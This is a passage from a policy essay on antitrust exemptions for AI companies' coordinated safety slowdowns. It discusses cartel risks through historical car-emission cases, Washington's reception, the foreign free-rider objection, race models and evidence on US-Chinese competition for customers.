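A member of Congress who shared Moorhead's aims could also consistently vote to protect some delays. For example, the joint limits on early access defended in Just Security as a guard against distillation would slow sales to protect a lead over foreign competitors. The existing act would still not cover them, because it excludes limits on sales whatever their purpose.

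A pause in AI development to prevent an accident or loss of control needs a different justification. Supporters could argue that a disaster would damage the American industry far more than a delay, or that buyers abroad will prefer the safest supplier. Those claims may be right, but the chip industry provides little evidence for them, because SEMATECH never asked its members to stop making better chips. Congress would have to decide whether the reduced risk was worth the delay and any advantage it gave foreign developers.

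## Would a safety exemption shelter a cartel?

An exemption for AI safety agreements could shelter a cartel, because a joint delay can raise the companies' profits whether or not it makes anyone safer. Congress could attach conditions that prevent the more obvious abuses. When officials and senators rejected Amodei's request for a waiver in September 2026, they talked mostly about the risk of a domestic cartel rather than China.

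### The reception in Washington

Three days after the essay appeared, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

One reason to worry about the two requests together is that an exemption lets existing companies stop competing with each other, while regulation can keep out newcomers who would otherwise take their customers. The administration had the newcomers in mind when it called the companies' request "moat-digging", as Law360 reported.

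David Sacks was the White House's AI adviser until March and still chairs the president's council of science advisers. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, but to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". Sacks wrote that the simplest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Taken literally, this is bad legal advice, because customers could sue over such an agreement even if Sacks approved of it.

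*Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) quotes two Republican senators who were blunter. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, accused AI executives of trying to "lock in our monopoly status". Josh Hawley said he would never consent to exempting three or four of the most powerful companies in history so that they could "collude together".

Republicans are divided on this, since Senator Banks co-sponsored the July bill. Hawley isn't against regulating AI either. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But two weeks later House Speaker Mike Johnson was promising "steady hands" and no legislation, according to *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026).

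Most of these remarks are about the companies' motives. The wording of an exemption matters more, because companies with worse motives could later use a rule that honest ones had asked for.

### How a joint delay could pay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers each earn $10 billion a year and spend $3 billion on a new model every six months, mainly to keep customers from leaving for the other two. If all three agree to launch once a year instead, each saves $3 billion a year and loses no customers. Subscribers pay the same price for models that improve half as often. The companies save the same amount whether the models were dangerous or harmless, so no one can tell from the saving whether they agreed for safety or for profit.

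Competition from developers outside a safety agreement would limit how much its members could profit from it. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said that concentration in AI did not seem to be a problem "right now", because at least five frontier developers kept overtaking each other (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). A slowdown that all five joined would suspend the competition Baasch described. If only three joined, they would risk losing customers to the other two. Foreign developers could also attract those customers, so a critic who thinks Chinese companies would quickly take the signatories' business has less reason to fear a profitable cartel.

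### The American smog-control agreement

American carmakers once pooled their work on pollution controls, and the Justice Department accused them of using the arrangement to delay the technology. In the early 1950s scientists traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. In response, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors set up a joint research programme through their trade association. From 1955 they licensed pollution-control patents to each other without royalties. This looked public-spirited, and it also meant that no company could gain much by finding a solution first.

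In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four companies and the association, alleging a conspiracy that went back to 1953. According to the complaint, the companies had agreed to install pollution controls only on a common date, and had tried to delay them on at least three occasions:

- In 1961 they put off a system for recycling engine fumes until the 1963 models outside California, although it was ready for the 1962 models and some companies were willing to install it.
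- In 1962 and 1963 they delayed an improvement to that system which California's regulators had indicated they would require.
- In 1964 they tried to keep exhaust controls off cars sold in California until the 1967 models.

Independent parts makers helped end the last of these delays. California law required exhaust controls once the state had approved at least two devices, and in 1964 it approved four of theirs. The carmakers then put their own systems on their 1966 models.

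The companies settled later in 1969 without a trial, a fine or an admission of wrongdoing, so no court found that they had broken the law. The settlement forbade them to agree on delays or exchange confidential information about pollution controls. It also required them to license patents to outsiders without royalties and restricted their joint statements to regulators about emission standards.

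In 1973 a federal appeals court held that farmers who blamed smog for crop damage could not sue for treble damages under the antitrust laws, because they were not part of the market for pollution equipment. Third parties harmed by an unsafe AI model could face the same obstacle if developers had agreed to delay a safeguard.

Government observers might have objected when the carmakers discussed a common installation date. An observer at meetings between AI developers could also stop talk about prices and customers, but not private calls afterwards. Observers may also come to favour the companies they watch. In *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026), the columnist Erick Erickson writes that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, approved no new major carrier in 40 years.

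California and the parts makers would have learned of the common date from published terms. But companies trying to delay pollution controls would hardly have published it. An exemption could deal with this by protecting only published promises. Companies that made a secret side deal could still be sued for treble damages, but only if someone discovered it.

An expiry date would stop a delay from outlasting the danger that justified it. But it would not prevent harm before that date, and companies might routinely get renewals. Congress could allow renewal only if a new test shows that the danger remains.

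### The German emissions agreement

The European Commission reached a formal finding in a similar case in July 2021. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, made diesel cars that injected a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. A larger tank would let a car use more of the fluid between refills and clean its exhaust better.

At regular technical meetings from 2009 to 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and shared estimates of how much fluid cars would use. The Commission found that all of them could have cleaned exhaust better than the law required, and that the meetings removed their uncertainty about whether a rival would do so. It treated this as an illegal restriction of technical development, under the same treaty article that would apply to an AI pause. The Commission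 had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without price-fixing or market-sharing.

The fines came to €875 million, of which Volkswagen owed about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed €727 million but paid nothing, because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also told the companies that parts of their cooperation were acceptable, namely standardising the opening through which drivers add the fluid, discussing quality standards for the fluid and developing dosing software.

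AI developers could misuse a common safety threshold in the same way. Suppose five of them agree to spend 30 days testing each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. This sets a minimum if any of them may test for longer, but it also becomes a maximum if they assure each other that nobody will. Customers then can't choose a more thoroughly tested model. Embedded evaluators might encourage this by accident if they published how long each developer tests, because every developer would then know how little testing it could do without falling behind the others.

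Narrow scope is the best protection against sheltering a cartel. An exemption could cover promises to add safeguards or hold back a model that fails a test, and exclude any promise to limit safety work. The July bill already has roughly this effect, because an agreement to test less would not reduce any of the risks the bill covers. But narrow scope would not stop developers from spending too long on a danger that the exemption covers.

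Both groups of carmakers held back protective technology. AI developers propose to delay a product while they make it safer, so the car cases are stronger evidence against some agreements on safety standards than against a pause. This complicates the usual legal ranking, in which standards are much easier to defend than a pause.

### Could small developers afford the rules?

A safety agreement can hurt small developers even if the large ones don't intend it to. Erickson argues in a column that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb easily but a startup cannot. A hypothetical audit costing $20 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a developer that brings in $20 billion, and 20 percent from one that brings in $100 million. Erickson says that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the column.

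Large developers may also propose rules that they already follow. Karpf objects that Amodei wants the government to require the whole industry to adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic has already introduced. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports a similar suspicion about OpenAI's call on 21 September for US-led international technical standards. But a company's existing practice may be the best evidence that a rule is workable. The rule is better judged by whether it reduces a known danger at a cost that other developers can bear.

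Open membership would stop large developers from refusing to share safety warnings or test results with a competitor that met the same conditions. It would not make audits cheaper, but Congress could exempt small developers from the expensive requirements or have the large ones pay for a shared testing laboratory.

Membership should also stay voluntary. The independent parts makers helped end the carmakers' last delay because they had not joined it. If every AI developer belonged to a pacing agreement, no outside developer could show that a safe model could come out sooner.

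Independent evaluators could stop companies from inventing a danger to justify a delay, because an outsider would check whether the model had failed its test. They could do less about a test that the companies had designed to suit themselves. They also might not be very independent. Sacks calls METR, the non-profit that Amodei suggested as an evaluator, "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

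Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned much less would be tempted to apply for those jobs, and matching that salary would probably mean depending on money from people with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's accounts before Enron collapsed. Charging all large developers a fee and having a public agency choose the evaluators would reduce this dependence.

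### Liability or guidance instead of an exemption

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay when their products cause harm. Karpf, who otherwise has little in common with Sacks, also favours holding AI companies liable, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC. Constantin notes that Europe is moving in this direction. From 9 December 2026, its rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

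Liability has an advantage over a joint delay because each company can respond to it without talking to its competitors, but it works less well for a catastrophe. A company worth $500 billion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent that damage. Victims also have to trace the harm to a particular model, which may be difficult after a cyberattack or an epidemic. Liability is therefore a better substitute for an exemption when the risk is an ordinary defect than when it is one of the dangers Amodei describes.

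*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes instead to structure the companies' safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". This could work for incident reports and testing, where the companies probably need little extra protection. It would not solve the legal problem of a joint delay, because companies can still agree to limit supply in a well-run meeting.

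Many antitrust specialists would also prefer that Congress not legislate. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published seven unnamed experts' answers to its question about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Two suggested business review letters, and one of them also mentioned FTC advisory opinions. Another thought a standards body could handle the problem under existing law. Only one expert seemed willing to accept an exemption, asking for "an exemption or guidance".

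These are a few invited opinions rather than a survey of the profession. The question also offered exemption and guidance as a single option, which makes the answers harder to count. One expert preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a statute. That flexibility would help if the first version turned out to permit collusion, but it would worry developers in the middle of a delay. Another expert wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better".

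### Which safeguards do the existing options have?

The July bill and section 708 of the Defense Production Act could each protect a joint delay, but their safeguards against a cartel differ.

| Condition | July bill (S. 5105) | Section 708 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Six named risks and an exclusive purpose | A possible direct threat to national defense, with no less anticompetitive option |
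| Government observers | None; companies only send a notice before a delay | A federal official chairs meetings, and the antitrust agencies monitor them |
| Independent evaluators | Not required | Not required |
| Published terms | No; notices stay secret | Yes |
| Open membership | Not required | Not guaranteed |
| Expiry date | No limit on the length of a delay | Five years, renewable |

The bill relies mainly on its narrow scope and on making companies prove their purpose if somebody sues. That is a weak defence against a secret cartel, because customers may not know about a delay. The carmakers' history suggests that Congress should at least require publication and put a time limit on each delay. Studies of research ventures found signs that some members had colluded, which is another reason for government monitoring.

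A detailed notice about a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker. Companies could keep those details confidential and still publish who had agreed to the delay, what they would delay, how long the delay would last, and which test would end it.

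## How does the foreign free-rider argument work?

Most of the criticism from Washington in September 2026 was about an American cartel. The foreign free-rider objection is different, because it could count against an agreement even if every signatory were honest and every delay made a model safer. It has four premises:

1. The signatories give something up, such as sales or research time.
2. The agreement does not bind developers abroad.
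3. Those developers are able to take what the signatories give up.
4. The loss outweighs the safety gained.

The objection holds only if all four claims are true of the same agreement. Even if the objection fails, the agreement may still be a bad idea for other reasons.

### Where the premises can fail

Some agreements require almost nothing of the companies that sign them. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, they spent some staff time and gave foreign companies no advantage. Even an agreement to slow development may set companies back less than expected. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) points out that OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If steadier work would have avoided some of those setbacks, pacing loses less time than it appears to when compared with uninterrupted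 top speed.

No American contract or exemption binds a Chinese developer. A verified deal between the American and Chinese governments could, and Fortune (2026) reports that some experts favour one modelled on nuclear arms control. But shortly before a summit in September 2026, Forlini (2026) reported that experts did not expect Trump and Xi to agree to an AI slowdown.

A foreign developer might still hold back for its own reasons. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game in which two firms continually choose how fast to develop, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Joint pacing replaces racing as the equilibrium when the danger is high, and either can happen at levels in between. A Chinese company might therefore slow down without signing an agreement,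 but only if it shared the Americans' view that the danger is high.

Foreign developers' ability to take what the signatories give up depends heavily on computer chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei proposed pacing and, in the same essay, urged the American government to block sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to Chinese buyers. He also wanted action against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres in other countries. With fewer chips, Chinese developers would find it harder to serve new customers or train stronger models during an American slowdown. But Beijing's reaction suggests that chip controls could also make a joint slowdown with China harder to negotiate.

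The last premise compares two harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 points. The slowdown is then worth it only if a Chinese lead would be less than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. If it would be a tenth as bad, the extra 20 points are equal to 2 points of catastrophe risk, which is less than the 5 points avoided. If it would be half as bad, they are equal to 10 points, which is more.

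*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) builds a similar judgement into a model of two countries. Its "winner's advantage" runs from 0, where coming first brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It also allows for losing control of AI to be worse than losing to a rival, in which case a country could prefer a moratorium out of self-interest.

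People who treat any loss to China as intolerable don't make this comparison. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

### Customers, capability and danger

A slowdown can lead to three different losses, and people debating China often confuse them. For example, a company that uses a Chinese chatbot to translate its emails gives China some revenue but no new weapon, yet a critic may infer from the popularity of Chinese models that China would gain a military advantage.

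**Customers may switch.** If American developers hold back a model, a business that wanted it could buy from Alibaba or DeepSeek instead. The best evidence would be what customers did when an American model became unavailable. Usage records from the weeks when export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market could show how many customers moved to another American company, moved to a Chinese one, or waited, and how many came back.

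**A capability lead may shrink.** Useful evidence would include how long Chinese developers take to match American models and how much they rely on copying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts from forecasters' judgement that a rival six months behind would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped. To fit both numbers, Gan's model has the rival getting about 81 percent of its early progress from the leader's advances. The rival gains less from those advances as it catches up, so a paused leader stays ahead for longer than the original gap suggests.

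A lead can also shrink without any slowdown. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by distilling or stealing models. Only the loss that an agreement causes should count against it.

**Danger may move abroad.** A foreign developer could build the hazardous system that the signatories held back, and do so less carefully. To measure this, researchers would need to test foreign models for the same dangerous abilities, examine the developers' safeguards, and estimate whether the American slowdown caused the foreign system to be built sooner. If a Chinese laboratory would have built it in the same month anyway, the agreement did not move the danger abroad.

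In Gan's scenario, slowing the leading country could lower or raise the worldwide chance of catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for a year and continues its safety research, that chance falls from 80 to 29 percent. If both countries pause, it falls to 27 percent. But some rules that slow the leader late in development, such as a monthly ceiling on risk, raise the world's risk even though they lower the leader's own, because they give the rival time to catch up when both countries' models are already very capable.

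These figures describe an invented scenario and depend on the strong assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country has built AI that surpasses the best human scientists. If the rival's development stayed dangerous after that, a pause would achieve much less.

### Gains that cost the signatories nothing

Strictly speaking, a free rider is someone who enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it. Chinese developers would be free riders if an American agreement made a worldwide accident less likely. They would also gain if American companies published a better test for deception, or a way to stop models from disabling the software that monitors them.

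Foreign companies do not harm the signatories by using their published safety research. That use can make the research more valuable, because Americans are safer if a Chinese model is less likely to escape control. Leakage should include only what outsiders take from the signatories and any safety gains they undo.

The line between safety research and other research isn't always clear. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes publishing safety findings from publishing findings that make models more capable, and notes that foreign rivals can read whatever American laboratories publish. Signatories that want to help foreign developers only with safety have to choose which findings to publish.

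### How many sales would outsiders take?

In a simple model from economics, a group restrains itself while smaller competitors outside it, called the fringe, sell as much as they like. Suppose customers buy a total of *Q* = *a* − *bp* subscriptions at price *p*, and the fringe supplies *cp* of them. When the price rises by a dollar, customers buy *b* fewer subscriptions in total and the fringe sells *c* more.

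The signatories sell the rest, which is *a* − (*b* + *c*)*p*. If they sell one subscription fewer, the price rises by 1/(*b* + *c*). The fringe responds by selling *c*/(*b* + *c*) more, and this fraction is called the leakage.

With *b* = 8 and *c* = 2, leakage is 2/10, or 20 percent. In the table, *a* is 1,000 and subscriptions are in thousands.

| | Before | After signatories cut sales by 100 |
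|---|---|---|
| Price | $50 | $60 |
| Signatories' sales | 500 | 400 |
| Fringe sales | 100 | 120 |
| Total sales | 600 | 520 |

The fringe picks up 20 of the 100 subscriptions, and the other 80 disappear because customers won't pay the higher price. If the fringe could expand more easily, with *c* at 32, leakage would be 80 percent.

Leakage depends on how fast outsiders can expand, so it could be high even if their market share is small today. Open-weight models could make expansion easy, because any company with enough chips can run them. The formula also assumes that customers see the products as interchangeable. If many customers would refuse to use a Chinese model, leakage is lower.

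Release pacing may leave prices unchanged, but it makes a subscription worth less than it would have been, which affects customers much like a price rise. The formula can therefore give a rough estimate of the sales that signatories would lose.

The free-rider argument works badly for AI capability. When a customer buys from DeepSeek instead of OpenAI, DeepSeek gains the sale that OpenAI loses, but both companies can use the same research discovery at once. Chinese researchers don't automatically discover more when American researchers discover less, and they may even slow down if they depend on copying American models.

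The formula is even less suitable for measuring danger. Sales leakage can't exceed 100 percent, because firms outside the agreement never gain more customers than the signatories lose, but a reckless foreign project could create more risk than the American slowdown removed.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random ability between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

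A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. Someone who thinks losing to China would be as bad as a catastrophe sets *e* at 1.

Suppose no team knows its own ability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *se*. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises, unless ability matters so much that every team chooses complete safety.

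If every team knows every other team's ability, the best team wins, and its safety depends on its lead. The leader cuts precautions until overtaking it would require more risk than the second team is willing to take. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.9, and one that is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* and *e* are both 1:

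| Number of teams | No team knows any abilities | Every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous in both columns. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own ability and cutting corners gives little advantage. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

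The model partly supports the objection, because a comfortable lead lets the leader be careful. Amodei similarly said in a ChinaTalk interview that if the United States and China were neck and neck, almost nothing would stop both from pressing ahead. But the model also suggests that an agreement among American companies alone would help, since it would reduce the number of teams racing separately.

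Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a race in which only one team commits to complete safety, but their assumptions imply what would happen. If two teams race knowing nothing about either side's ability, with *μ* and *e* still at 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If one commits to complete safety, the other's best choice is about 0.82, because it no longer needs to take as much risk to win. The less careful team then wins two times out of three, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 12 percent. The careful team's chance of winning safely rises from 25 to 33 percent.

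In this example, restraint is still worthwhile even though the outsider takes the lead more often. The result changes if cutting corners matters much more than ability. With *μ* at 0.1, restraint lowers the careful team's chance of winning safely from 2.5 percent to 0.6 percent, and the chance of disaster from 95 percent to about 9 percent. A government that thought defeat as bad as disaster would prefer to race despite the 95 percent chance of disaster, but almost anyone else would prefer the careful policy.

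The finding that knowing about rivals adds to the danger is a poor argument against inspections, because each team in the model chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and they end up in a war of attrition when they can't observe each other well. An agreement needs information about whether others have stopped, even if news of a rival close behind can also tempt a leader to hurry.

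### Who makes the objection

The argument is older than the proposals of 2026. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who named Chinese domination as AI's greatest risk in an essay opposing safety regulation. Transformer notes that the people who tell this story benefit from it, which is a good reason to check their evidence but doesn't make them wrong.

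David Sacks used the free-rider argument to oppose regulation in August 2026, a month before he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without an antitrust exemption. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks compared a federal AI agency to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said models would wait in long queues for approval, which would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints".

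Kahn replied that some of China's AI rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than America's. So Chinese developers do face regulation, but a labelling rule does little to slow the training of a new model. Sacks's point about queues applies better to compulsory approval than to an agreement whose members set their own timetable.

Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying that whoever wins AI, wins. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country couldn't have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China, according to Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable but also thought staying ahead was important. Johnson's objection applies to a full pause, but Amodei proposed only slowing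 training.

Leavy (2026) gives a more detailed version in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, on the British website UnHerd. He thinks a country can win either by producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. He argues that inspections and tests before release don't suit models that anyone can download and change, and that China already leads in such models. His main evidence is that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months.

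Download counts are some evidence of which models developers choose to build on, but little evidence of revenue or of who will reach superintelligence first. Kahn reports that Amodei has also said he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models. Leavy's concern would be strongest if an agreement required every signatory to be able to withdraw a model after release, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

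### What does it mean to lead?

Amodei accepts much of the objection. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026), he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He thinks that even if those projects avoided an accident, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead.

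Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains what a lead is. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, and an American company that took first place in September might lose it to a Chinese one in October. AI-controlled drones also require minerals, factories and trained soldiers, which a better model doesn't supply.

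Bauschard would ask what one side could do that the other couldn't prevent. China would have a serious advantage, for example, if it could attack American infrastructure with AI and American systems couldn't detect the attack or recover from it. This is a better test than a general ranking of models. It also affects how Amodei's limit would work, because a six-month lead in writing software might leave plenty of time for a delay, while a one-month lead in cyber defence might leave almost none.

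Bauschard also argues, less convincingly, that Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but assumes that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese government. The quoted passage covers both cases, since it mentions the risk of an accident and then military domination.

Bauschard also warns that a very large American lead could be dangerous. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were about to gain a permanent advantage, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development before that happened. A slowdown that shrank the American lead could make such a crisis less likely, and the comparison should include that benefit too.

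## Do Chinese and American AI products compete for the same customers?

Chinese and American AI products compete hard for cheap, routine work, but much less for the work that businesses pay most for. American companies still earn most of the revenue, while Chinese models handle a large and growing volume of tasks, many of them for American customers. How much the signatories would lose from a delay depends on what their customers would do in the meantime.

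### How economists measure overlap

Two products are substitutes if buyers switch between them when one gets worse or more expensive. To decide which products belong in the same market, competition authorities imagine that a single company, the "hypothetical monopolist", owns a group of them. If that company could profitably raise its price by a small amount, usually 5 percent, the group is a market, because too few buyers would switch to products outside it.

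Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company owned every American chatbot, charged 100 customers $20 a month each and spent $11 a month serving each one. It would earn $900 a month. At $21 it would earn $10 from each customer, so it would need to keep 90 of them to earn as much as before. If only six left, the increase would be profitable, and American chatbots would be a separate market. If 15 left for DeepSeek, the increase would reduce the company's profit, and the market would have to include DeepSeek.

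The 2023 American merger guidelines apply this test to worse terms as well as higher prices, so it can also cover the delayed release of a model. But the test gives only a yes or no answer, while the diversion ratio measures how closely two products compete. It is the share of customers leaving one product who switch to a given rival.

In the next example, also invented, an American developer with 1,000 business customers delays a model by three months.

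| What its customers do | It delays alone | All leading American developers delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 700 | 850 |
| Move to another American company | 210 | 0 |
| Move to a Chinese company | 45 | 90 |
| Move to another foreign company | 15 | 30 |
| Stop buying AI | 30 | 30 |

If the developer delays alone, 300 customers leave and 45 of them choose a Chinese company, a diversion ratio of 15 percent. If all the American developers delay, 90 of the 150 who leave choose a Chinese company, which is 60 percent. The ratio quadruples, but the number of customers lost to China only doubles, because many people who would have moved to another American company now have no reason to move. A high diversion ratio can therefore go with a fairly small loss. (The leakage of sales described earlier is the diversion ratio from all signatories to all outsiders, here 120 out of 150.)

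Nobody seems to have published such figures for a real delay, so estimates have to start from what customers buy now.

### Consumer chatbots

Consumers can change chatbots in minutes. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, its free app became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States. Download charts are weak evidence of lasting competition, though, because they include people who try an app once and people who keep using ChatGPT alongside it.

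Price gives Chinese companies little advantage with these users, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have free versions. Many people also use chatbots for tasks that last year's models did well enough, so they might not notice if a new model came out two months late. An American developer that delayed a release briefly would probably lose few consumers to Chinese companies. A Chinese app that did something new and popular would be a bigger threat.

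### Company contracts

The largest set of figures on business spending comes from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo estimates that by September 2026 businesses were spending $177 billion a year on using AI, and that 69 percent of this went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also estimates that Anthropic received 55 percent of spending on programming interfaces (APIs), through which a company's own software calls a model, while OpenAI received 31 percent and Google 9 percent.

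The Chinese journalist 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元* that open-weight models took only 4 percent of spending on models in Menlo's survey of almost 400 American decision-makers. Kimi, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, had 61 percent of the open-weight spending, and Chinese models together had 89 percent. Chinese open-weight models therefore took about 3.6 percent of what these businesses spent on models.

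When economists know only market shares, they sometimes assume that customers who leave one company divide among the others in proportion to those shares. On that assumption, if only Anthropic delayed a model, OpenAI would get 69 percent of the business Anthropic lost, Google 20 percent and Chinese developers 8 percent. If all three American companies delayed, Chinese developers would get about 72 percent of the business the three lost. This method probably overstates the Chinese gain, because customers who would leave over a late model tend to be those who most want the newest one, and a cheaper, weaker model is a poor replacement for them.

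Ramp provides corporate cards and expense software, so it can see what its customers pay for without surveying them. Its report *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) looks at model-serving platforms, which sell access to many models, including Chinese ones. In June 2026, 5.8 percent of the businesses that spent money on AI used such a platform, and 96.4 percent of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The share using a platform rose to 6.1 percent in July, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

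So far, most American businesses that try Chinese models seem to use them alongside American ones. Ramp's measure may overcount users of Chinese models, since a platform customer may be using only American or European ones, but it also misses businesses that run Kimi on their own chips.

A small number of customers could still take a lot of revenue away from American developers. The typical business using these platforms spent $248 per employee on AI in June, against $10.59 for the typical AI customer. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian 2026), a later update from Ramp's lead economist, reports that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. If that 1 percent moved a fifth of its spending to Chinese models, the two developers would lose 16 percent of their revenue even if they kept every customer.

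### Did Anthropic almost never lose a deal?

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said at Davos that the company had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). He also argued there on 20 January 2026 against selling advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

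The evidence from that time fits the remark. Menlo's previous report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), put Chinese open-weight models at about 1 percent of enterprise API use. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 of the world's largest companies and described an "emerging oligopoly" that continued to dominate. Like Menlo, Andreessen Horowitz, where Wang and colleagues work, isn't neutral, because it has invested in OpenAI. But Ramp's payment records support the same conclusion, and Ramp doesn't depend on either developer's success.

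Still, lost deals are a poor measure of competition from cheap models. A company can keep its contract with Anthropic and send its easier tasks to Kimi, and Anthropic won't record a lost deal. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes businesses using cheap models for summaries, customer service and routine coding, and expensive ones for the hardest problems. A startup that chose DeepSeek without asking Anthropic for a price wouldn't count as a lost deal either. Amodei was probably right about large contracts in January, but his remark is weak evidence of how much work was already moving elsewhere, and that amount has grown since.

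### Tokens and dollars

Developers usually charge for API use by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. The most often cited evidence of Chinese success is the number of tokens that pass through OpenRouter, a marketplace where one account gives access to hundreds of models.

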